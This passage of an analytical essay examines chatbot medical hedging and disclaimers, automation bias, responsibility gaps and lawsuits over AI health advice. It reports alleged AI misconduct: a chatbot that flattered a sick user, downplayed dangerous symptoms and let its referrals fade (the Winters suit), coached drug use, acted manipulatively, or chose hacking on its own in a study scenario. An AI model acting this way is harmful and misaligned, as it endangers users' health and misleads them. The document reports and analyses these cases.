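Software makers could cut the least useful warnings, but Ridgely and Greenberg argue that fear of lawsuits stops them. They say makers' lawyers advise that omitting a drug interaction could lead to a claim, so makers include nearly every interaction they know of. The makers then forbid hospitals by contract to change how severe a warning appears. *Clinical decision support systems could be modified* also reports that makers limit changes because they fear liability if someone removes a warning that could have prevented harm.

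The incentive is lopsided, as it is under California's Proposition 65, because warnings take up doctors' time, not the maker's. Suppose an interaction harms one in 10,000 patients who take both drugs, and dismissing its alert takes a doctor ten seconds. Preventing one injury would take nearly 28 hours of doctors' time, even if every doctor heeded the alert.

This arrangement is worst for doctors. The software records each warning and override, so doctors who can't read every alert leave a record of ignoring them. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22". They propose that experts agree on a shorter list of clinically significant interactions, which would make alerts more useful and give software makers some protection for leaving out the rest.

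Lawsuits were rare. Ridgely and Greenberg write that there was "practically no case law", and their search of one national database of jury verdicts and settlements returned 22 results for drug interactions, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. They also point out that a plaintiff could argue that excessive warnings are a defect because they make the useful ones ineffective, so it wasn't clear that over-warning protected the makers at all. Their account is good evidence that makers had a motive to over-warn, but they don't estimate how many alerts the fear of lawsuits added. Other causes, such as the difficulty of tailoring warnings to each patient, probably contributed.

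Chatbots' medical disclaimers have become rarer, although critics often assume that chatbots are adding more warnings, as hospital software has. One possible reason is that a chatbot user who tires of warnings can switch to a competitor, while a hospital doctor has to use whatever software the hospital bought. Patients using a chatbot their hospital bought would be in a position closer to the doctor's, and that chatbot might well warn about everything.

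### How the same person can defer and dismiss

The same clinicians trust software too much in some cases and too little in others. The students in the prescribing experiment withheld a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases with false alerts and overrode 8.3% of correct alerts, sometimes because the patient already took the drug regularly.

Both errors follow from difficulty in telling good advice from bad. Suppose a clinician can't tell them apart at all and follows a share *f* of the advice. They will follow a share *f* of the wrong advice and reject a share 1 − *f* of the right advice, and

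over-reliance + under-reliance = *f* + (1 − *f*) = 1.

Making this person more sceptical lowers *f*, which reduces one error and increases the other by the same amount. The total falls only if the person gets better at telling right advice from wrong. For the students, the total was about 0.73 (0.64 + 0.08, with the discrepancy due to rounding), so they could tell the difference somewhat, but not well.

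The value *f* settles at depends on experience with the system. The students saw one alert per case and had heard that the alerts were highly accurate, so they mostly followed them. A hospital doctor who has dismissed thousands of useless alerts has learned to ignore most alerts. That doctor may still assume that a dangerous drug combination would trigger a warning, and so rely on the absence of one. The same doctor could click away a warning about ibuprofen and then miss a different interaction because no warning appeared, although the studies of override rates didn't look for this.

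The way advice is presented can change how often physicians over-rely on it or distrust it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3, one of which worked as an agent. With the ordinary version, over-reliance was 27.4% and distrust of correct output was 52.9%. With the agent, the figures were 23.9% and 4.6%. Physicians therefore distrusted far less of the agent's good advice without accepting more of its bad advice. The paper counted anything below the highest of three ranks of reliance as distrust, so some of that 52.9% may have been mild caution.

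### Hedging in radiology reports

Radiologists were hedging in writing long before language models did. A radiologist describes a scan for the doctor who ordered it, often without having met the patient. The radiologist may write that a shadow on the lung "could represent infection" and end the report with "clinical correlation recommended", which means that the referring doctor should compare the finding with the patient's symptoms, examination and blood tests.

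At its best, a radiologist's advice to correlate clinically leaves the referring doctor the part of the judgment that the doctor is better placed to make. The radiologist can't hear the patient cough or see from the image that the patient has had a fever for three days, which would make infection much more likely. At its worst, the advice is a reflex, no more informative than a notice under every chatbot answer, and the referring doctor may suspect that the radiologist added it for self-protection. More specific advice, such as "Correlate with fever and white cell count," would tell the doctor what to look for.

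Breast radiology has gone further and replaced much of this wording with the BI-RADS scale that Dratsch and colleagues used. Its categories help doctors decide on the next step, though they are not diagnoses. "Probably benign", for instance, means a chance of cancer of no more than 2% and usually leads to another scan after a few months instead of a biopsy. The referring doctor is still left with some doubt, but doesn't have to guess how large it is or what to do about it. The mammogram experiment also shows that a wrong suggestion about which category to choose can still mislead doctors, even when the scale is clear.

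A chatbot's "please consult your doctor" is less useful than a radiologist's hedge because it leaves the question with the user, who has more information than the chatbot but often doesn't know which parts of it matter. The radiologist writes to someone who has both medical training and more information about the patient.

### What carries over to the public

Chatbot users very probably have the same difficulty spotting wrong advice. Experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than beginners, and most chatbot users know less about medicine than a beginning radiologist. Medical students with a drug reference one click away didn't check the advice enough, so a link or a notice under a chat box is unlikely to help chatbot users much more.

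The bias also doesn't seem to depend on the adviser being a machine. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three studies of public decisions in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a person, and civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm.

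Override rates carry over to chatbots much less well. Drug alerts interrupt doctors who are doing something else and usually already have a plan. A chatbot user has asked for the answer and may have no plan, so they have less reason to dismiss it. Regular users could still stop noticing a caveat that appears in every answer, but the fact that doctors reject 88% of drug alerts is no reason to expect users to reject a chatbot's advice at the same rate.

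It is harder to judge whether formal responsibility makes people more careful. Doctors follow wrong advice even though they know they will have to answer for a bad decision, which suggests that telling chatbot users "the decision is yours" won't make them careful. The Goddard review lists emphasising accountability among the measures that reduce automation bias, but Lyell and colleagues cite a study of accountability among the attempts that have had little success. In the experiments with made-up cases, nobody had to answer for the outcome, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with real patients.

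Most of these studies also gave clinicians wrong advice without hedging it. They show how readily trained people follow a mistaken suggestion, but the experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence of how hedging affects ordinary readers.

The errors of omission are probably the most relevant to someone with a sore back. A person who takes lisinopril and whose chatbot recommends ibuprofen without mentioning diuretics is in the same position as the medical students whose software missed the danger, but has less training and no drug reference on the screen.

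## Who feels responsible and who gets the blame

Suppose a chatbot tells the person on lisinopril that ibuprofen is "probably fine for a few days, but I'm not sure". The person also takes a diuretic, but the chatbot never asked about other tablets. After a week on ibuprofen, they are in hospital with a kidney injury. Critics of hedging say nobody is responsible for an outcome like this, but whether they are right depends on what they mean by "responsible".

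### Five senses of responsibility

| Sense | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused the harm | Whose actions led to the injury? | The user's, and those of the company whose chatbot suggested the tablets |
| Having the duty | Who was supposed to prevent it? | The company, by testing its chatbot, and perhaps the user, by reading the packet |
| Deserving blame | Who fell short of what others could fairly expect? | Disputed |
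| Owing compensation | Who should pay for the harm? | Depends on the law and on any insurance |
| Feeling responsible | Who thinks of it as their own doing? | Probably the user, since the company may never hear about it |

The claim that nobody is responsible is plainly false in the first sense and hard to defend in the second. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of reactions to harm caused by AI, asked people to rate the extent of each party's obligations. The average ratings were 4.93 for the system's user, 4.33 for its developer and 3.27 for the AI, so people saw substantial obligations overall.

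Injured patients can be compensated even when nobody did anything wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes New Zealand's scheme for personal injuries, which began in 1974. Since 2005, patients there have not had to prove a medical error. They qualify if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their treatment, and in return they can't sue for damages. The paper proposes that similar schemes cover AI that advises health professionals, but it excludes systems that patients use directly, so the proposal wouldn't help the person with the sore back.

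### The argument that nobody deserves the blame

The claim has its best chance of being true in the third sense. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

Premise 1: The model cannot answer for itself.

Premise 2: The company said that the user decides.

Premise 3: The user did not know enough to decide well.

Conclusion: Nobody can fairly be blamed for the injury.

Few people would dispute the first premise, since punishing a chatbot achieves nothing. The second is true of the written terms. According to *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (2026), OpenAI's terms require users to check the output for accuracy and use it at their sole risk. The third fits the Oxford study, in which members of the public could barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones.

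But the conclusion follows from these three premises only if we also assume that a company escapes blame by telling users the decision is theirs.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the classic argument for responsibility gaps, although he was writing about machines that learn, not disclaimers. He holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between suitable alternatives. An ordinary product's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by setting out exactly how the product will behave. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

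A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and the operator didn't choose it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them.

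Matthias's account supports the argument about hedging less than it first seems to. A manual passes on responsibility because users can learn from it what to expect. They can't learn that from "AI can make mistakes", so by Matthias's standard it gives them very little control. "Unless you take a diuretic" gives them much more. He adds in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it if the manual didn't properly advertise its dangers. A chatbot company could reply that its notice does advertise the danger, but that reply would be more convincing if the notice included the failures the company knows about, such as the chatbot not asking what other medicines someone takes.

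In another footnote, Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to verify every diagnosis would settle who is responsible, but the system exists because those places have no expert. "Please consult your doctor" has the same problem when the user turned to a chatbot because they couldn't reach a doctor.

### Many hands

An older explanation for missing responsibility is that too many people contributed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses a 1996 article in which Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were software bugs, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

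Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to tell which individuals were responsible. At least as many people shape a chatbot. Some rate the training answers, others write the rules for the model's behaviour, and lawyers draft the terms. A hospital or pharmacy may then add its own instructions.

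Having many contributors mainly makes responsibility hard to trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the related point that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. An investigator who gives up after interviewing 40 engineers hasn't shown that all 40 were blameless. The company as a whole may deserve blame for how it organised their work, even if no single engineer does.

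### Objections to the gap

The simplest objection is that companies choose the design and the wording. A company that could have trained its chatbot to ask about diuretics, but displayed a notice instead, made a decision that others can criticise. The company can't predict every answer, but it can measure how often the chatbot's answers about medicines are wrong. Similarly, a drug company doesn't know which patient will suffer a side effect, but it must still study how often the side effect occurs. Matthias's argument is also weaker for a chatbot whose underlying model stays the same from one user to the next, because the company can test that model before releasing it.

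Users can be at fault too. The ibuprofen packet carries a warning that people with high blood pressure should ask a doctor, and a pharmacist could have answered the question in ten minutes. How much blame a user deserves depends on what they had reason to suspect. Someone who knew that ibuprofen and diuretics don't mix and took both anyway was careless, but someone who had only the AI's "I'm not sure" to go on had a much weaker reason to ask a doctor or pharmacist.

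Even a trained person can follow bad advice without being careless. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% chance that the patient has condition A, which fits the symptoms, and she treats the patient for A. The patient turns out to have a much less likely condition that makes the treatment dangerous. By the usual legal standard she may be negligent, because a specialist would have decided correctly. But Holm and colleagues argue that her working conditions "set up" the mistake, and that most doctors who over-rely on such a system are not negligent.

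If the system's percentages are accurate, 24 of every 100 doctors who follow it in cases like this will treat the wrong condition, although they made the best available choice. Some harm is bad luck, and Matthias accepts this for older technology as well: if a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay cause a technician to lose a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Critics of hedging therefore have a complaint only if the hedge lets someone avoid blame they deserve, not merely because nobody is to blame.

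Some philosophers reject the idea of a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. Kiener, cited in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), describes "responsibility abundance", in which clear attribution fails because several parties could each be responsible. The kidney injury looks more like abundance than a gap. The company could have done better, and perhaps the user could have too, so it is hard to divide the blame between them.

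### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually blame someone for an accident. Elish argues that they often blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They relied on a misleading indirect reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but she gives more weight to the poorly designed control room and to managers who had cut corners on maintenance.

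The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to the arrangement between a chatbot and its user. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now flying manually, failed to recover from a stall that should have been easy to correct. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew before the crash that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

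Elish points out that under US rules the pilot has final authority over operating the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If an accident then happens during the handover, on paper only the pilot can have failed. A notice that tells users to check important answers could work the same way. The chatbot would have performed as described even when it was wrong, and the failure would belong to the person who didn't check.

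People often mention crumple zones and responsibility gaps together, but Elish's idea of a crumple zone predicts misplaced blame, while a responsibility gap means that nobody can fairly be blamed. If she is right about chatbots, critics have a good case when they say that users get blamed for decisions they barely controlled, but not when they say that nobody gets blamed.

Elish doesn't claim that every complex system has a crumple zone. After the Therac-25 overdoses, blame fell on the manufacturer and not on the technicians. The machine had shown an error message indicating that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians had no way to know anything was wrong. The public also heard about the accidents only after investigators had spent months finding the cause. This comparison suggests that a hedge could leave the user with more of the blame. Someone who was told "ibuprofen is fine"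 resembles the technician, because nothing indicated a problem. Someone who was told "I'm not sure" looks more like the pilot, who heard the alarm and did the wrong thing.

Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often the wrong person gets blamed. The operators she studied were also employees, and most of her cases put other people at risk. When health advice goes wrong, the user is usually the one who gets hurt, so others may blame them less.

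Doctors may also be the ones held responsible. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said that responsibility stays with them although they don't control how the tools work. One wanted developers to share it but thought this unlikely. Most of the AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* agreed that clinicians carry the final responsibility, although some said it could shift back to developers who hadn't made clear what their system was for. In *Perceptions and Attitudes of Chinese Oncologists Toward Endorsing AI-Driven Chatbots*, several oncologists were reluctant even to recommend a chatbot to patients because they feared being blamed if a patient followed its advice and took the wrong medicine.

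### What happens to blame when someone else decides

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish each other. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also let B choose. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair split could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time.

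| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A handed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A handed the choice to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the choice to B reduced A's punishment by about 70%. In the version without punishment, 17% of A players delegated, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Delegating was also the most profitable choice for A.

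When B decided instead of A, blame shifted between the two players, but their total punishment hardly changed, going from 5.02 points to 5.27. With the die, the total fell by only about a quarter, from 4.99 to 3.66. That drop is the closest result in this experiment to a responsibility gap.

A hedged answer resembles this game in two ways. If the company is A and leaves the choice to the user, the user is B and gets most of the blame. If the user is A and leaves the choice to a chatbot, which, like a die, can't be punished, the user still keeps about two-thirds of the blame. The comparison is loose because the players were choosing to take money from others, while the chatbot user made a mistake about their own health.

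Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to divide responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome. This predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on how unkind a player's intentions were. A simplified version for advice might be

adviser's share = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) and user's share = (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the chance that the user would have made the mistake without the advice and *p*₁ is the chance after reading it. With the error rates from Kim and colleagues' experiment (35.3% without AI, 67.0% after an unhedged wrong answer and 48.0% after a first-person hedge), the adviser's share would be 49% without the hedge and 20% with it.

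These shares are rough, and the formula describes how people punish, which may not be fair. Under the formula, a hedge lowers the adviser's share only to the extent that it changes what people do. A notice that everybody ignores leaves *p*₁ unchanged, so by this measure, printing it does not reduce the company's share of the blame.

### How observers judge people who follow AI advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a chatbot user's situation. Decision-makers could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon offset charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, that recommended one of the two options. Another 633 Americans then judged the choices and could give up some of their own pay to fine the decision-makers.

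For a selfish choice, these evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishment when the decision-maker had received no advice, 4.33 when the person had followed selfish advice from the AI, and 4.35 when that advice came from a human. Following selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about 20% with either adviser. Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all with the decision-maker) to 100 (all with the adviser). When the person followed selfish advice, the AI was rated 35.7 and the human adviser 37.8, so the decision-maker kept nearly two-thirds of the responsibility in both cases.

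Evaluators could fine only the decision-maker and weren't told about the company behind the AI. That omission probably affected how much they blamed the decision-maker. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the story included the developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one. An experiment that mentions only the user and the chatbot may therefore make users seem more blameworthy than they would if the developer were included.

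Carro and Lagnado also varied who decided to hack. When the user asked the AI only to make money and the AI chose hacking by itself, participants rated the AI's blame at 73.7 out of 100 and the user's at 49.7. When the user told the AI to hack, the ratings were 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for the user. They then swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out, which is closer to following a chatbot's advice. Participants now saw the human as the greater cause, even when the human did exactly what the AI had done in the original story.

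Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar tendency in four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The best-fitting explanation was that people saw the AI as less free to act differently. The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

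By contrast, Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, found that a human reviewer's perceived responsibility fell as the AI did more. The reviewer's rating on a seven-point scale was 5.56 when the AI only searched documents, 4.44 when it drafted a recommendation, and 3.87 when the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenarios also took away the reviewer's opportunities to intervene, so the AI's larger role may not be the reason for the drop. The participant records are also incomplete, and the score averages answers about legal responsibility, blame and duty, which Liu and Li describe as related but not equivalent.

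These results are easier to reconcile if observers assign blame mainly according to who could have acted differently. They blame a reviewer less if the reviewer had little power to intervene, and they blame a person more for freely carrying out an AI's suggestion. The user with the kidney injury was free not to take the ibuprofen, so observers would probably give them a good share of the blame.

Few people in this research concluded that no one was responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, some participants couldn't decide whom to blame, and one said that "it just feels wrong". But only two people in one scenario and one in another said that no party was responsible.

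A more realistic worry is that people will blame the chatbot itself. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* suggests that AI can be a convenient target, because blame doesn't harm it as it would a person, and accusing it is less likely to wrong someone innocent. If people blame only the chatbot, the injured person gets nothing and the company is under no pressure to improve it.

### Whether people feel responsible

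People may ask for advice partly to avoid being solely responsible for a decision. *Taking advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) found that experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer interpreted this as sharing responsibility when mistakes would have serious consequences. It could also be ordinary caution, since a second opinion is more useful when more is at stake.

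It isn't clear that an AI is good for sharing responsibility. Bertina and Shakeri describe research in which people saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms, but they also say that algorithms become more attractive to people who want to share or diffuse responsibility. This is strange, because an adviser seen as less responsible can take on less of the responsibility. Leib and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from humans instead.

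People who take AI advice may misjudge how much of the decision was theirs. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its influence and believed they had decided independently. Someone who believes this could feel fully responsible for a choice the chatbot largely made, which is close to what critics of hedging describe. *Rethinking personhood and agency* raises the opposite concern, that users will say "the system decided" and feel less responsible than they are.

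Both could be true of the same person at different times. Bertina and Shakeri write that users may see a chatbot as just a tool they can ignore, and any bad result as clearly their own responsibility, yet in practice feel able to shift part of that responsibility to the system or its designers. The studies by Nyilasy and colleagues offer some support. In the one that compared both points of view, people who imagined being the human in an AI team gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility, while people judging someone else in that position gave that person 64.1. Those who imagined themselves in the AI team therefore excused themselves a little, but they still accepted about 10 points more than people who imagined working with another human.

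Feeling responsible doesn't necessarily make people more careful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of control had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. People who trusted the system more were also less likely to stay alert enough to take over. If chatbot users are similar, telling them "the decision is yours" could leave them feeling guilty after a bad outcome without making them check anything beforehand.

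### Whether hedges shift the blame

None of these experiments varied whether the AI's advice had a hedge or a disclaimer. *But it sounded confident* included both but didn't ask participants whom they would blame. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of hedging on blame or felt responsibility, so this part of the critics' claim is untested.

In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators spent 6.03 points on punishing decision-makers who acted selfishly against the AI's advice to be generous, compared with 5.41 points when decision-makers acted selfishly without any advice. Observers might likewise judge a user who ignores a chatbot's referral, such as "ask a pharmacist first", more harshly than one whose chatbot never mentioned a pharmacist.

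Blame is harder to predict after a hedge such as "Probably fine, but I'm not sure." Observers could be more lenient with the user if they treat the hedge as bad advice the user followed, but not if they treat it as a warning the user ignored. They might also hold the wording against the company, like the participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment who thought the system hedged to absolve itself. A good test would show observers the same injury after a plain answer, a hedge, a disclaimer and a referral, name the company in every version, and ask separately about cause, duty, blame and compensation. It would also ask users themselves how responsible they felt, preferably after a real decision.

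## How courts and regulators treat the claim that the user decides

A notice that tells users to check a chatbot's answers can help a company in court. The company can argue that the notice is part of a contract in which the user accepted the risk. It can argue that nobody should have taken the answer as fact after such a warning, or that posting the warning shows the company was careful. It can also blame the user for not checking and ask to pay less in damages. Courts treat these arguments differently, so whether "the user decides" works as a defence depends on who was hurt and how.

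### What users agree to

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms put the risk on the user, and OpenAI's add that people should not rely on the output as a sole source of truth. News outlets reported in April 2026 that Microsoft's terms for the consumer version of its Copilot chatbot described the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. Microsoft replied that the phrase was left over from Copilot's early days as a companion to Bing search and that the company would change it.

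Such terms offer a chatbot company little protection when someone is physically injured, and are more useful against claims for financial loss. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using a contract term or a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Under the Act, knowing about a notice does not by itself mean that a person accepted the risk. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, states that disclaimers and waivers do not bar product liability claims for injuries from new products.

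Terms that require users to check the output are also of little use against people who never accepted them. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes a suit by the insurer Nippon Life, which alleges that ChatGPT pushed a woman to breach a settlement and file dozens of pointless motions against the company. The woman may have agreed to check ChatGPT's output, but the insurer is suing over its own losses.

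### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow claims after the trip.

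Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's small claims tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and won the difference, C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

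The link worked much like an instruction to check important information, and the airline relied on it in its defence. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. One practical argument for this view is that if 10,000 customers each spent three minutes checking the wrong answer, they would spend 500 hours looking for an error that the airline could correct once.

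The decision is well known but narrow. It does not bind other courts, and the chatbot's answer had no hedge. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those terms would have protected the airline. If the chatbot had written "you may be able to claim later, but check the policy first", Moffatt would have found it harder to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. Air Canada also wrote the policy that its chatbot got wrong, whereas OpenAI has no control over medical facts such as how ibuprofen affects the kidneys.

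### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won the best-known case in which warnings mattered. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a web link. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after further attempts it produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for libel, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

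*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists three separate grounds for the ruling. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damages. Either of the last two grounds would probably have been enough to defeat the claim even if ChatGPT had carried no warnings.

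Warnings contributed to two of the grounds. Riehl had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which supported the finding that he should not have believed it. The judge also counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to avoid harm, along with its work to reduce invented answers. Besides seeing these notices, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and its replies in that conversation said that it could not open the link and that its information ended before the lawsuit began. Those replies were much better warnings than "ChatGPT can make mistakes" because they were about the specific answer he was reading.

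Riehl was also an unusually careful user. He realised within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he did not publish it. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, welcomes the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and encourages journalists to check. If a newspaper printed such an accusation without checking, the person harmed would have a better case against the newspaper than against OpenAI. In that situation, the warning would move liability to the user.

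This reasoning may not apply to the person with the sore back. Libel requires a false statement that readers would take as fact, so a warning that keeps them from taking it that way can defeat the whole claim. A claim for a kidney injury has no such requirement, and the injured person instead has to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm.

### The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

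A group of cases in California may show how far a notice protects a company when a user is physically hurt. On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI over advice from GPT-4o, an older model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and wait for eight to ten more episodes before treating the problem as serious. Hours before he collapsed, it described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". He nearly died in July 2025 from blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused.

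Winters alleges that ChatGPT's caution faded as he used it more. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result without that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan. *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the allegation of fading disclaimers has direct implications for informed consent. The standing label, which Winters calls small and meagre, stayed the same: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info."

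According to the complaint, he tried to check ChatGPT's advice by repeatedly asking it whether it was certain that he didn't need professional care. Members of his church thought he should go to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse, but the chatbot allegedly praised him for staying at home. These are allegations, and OpenAI may give the court a different account of the conversations.

One of his claims is that OpenAI failed to warn him properly. To win on this point, he has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. OpenAI could argue that a larger label would not have helped him, citing the experiments in which disclaimers had little effect.

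But the same evidence supports his other main claim, that the product was badly designed. A company can't easily argue both that no warning would have worked and that its warning made the product safe enough. Under the Restatement, a warning also does not generally excuse a company that could reasonably have made the design safer. For the person on lisinopril, the safer design would be a chatbot that asks about diuretics. If testing showed that this design was practical, a notice under the chat box would be a weak excuse for not building it.

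OpenAI might do better to argue that advice isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified with the help of a reference book. A US appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A court could treat a failure to ask about other tablets as either design or expression.

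Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Under California's evidence rules, a court can presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and the breach caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to someone the law was meant to protect. OpenAI would then have to show that it took due care. Winters cites two laws. One has long barred unlicensed people from practising medicine. The other bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed human professional, but according to the complaint it took effect around 1 January 2026, about six months after his injury. The older law is therefore the better basis for his claim, if a court accepts that a company can practise medicine through software.

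SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that Winters wants the court to halt OpenAI's new health feature until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI launched the feature the day after the lawsuit and cautioned that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong.

Other families and users have brought similar suits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers one by the parents of Samuel Nelson, a student who died after ChatGPT allegedly recommended a combination of drugs. According to the suit, ChatGPT at first refused to answer his questions about drugs, but an updated model began coaching him in 2024. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that the version involved is no longer available. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice,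 leading to mental health crisis* reports that a man from Washington state sued in October 2026 over advice on choosing and dosing medicines. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the drug that was keeping her alive.

No court in these suits seems to have ruled yet on whether a notice shifts liability. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California has brought together several older cases about GPT-4o before one court in San Francisco. An early ruling there could therefore influence many claims.

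### Blaming the user for part of the harm

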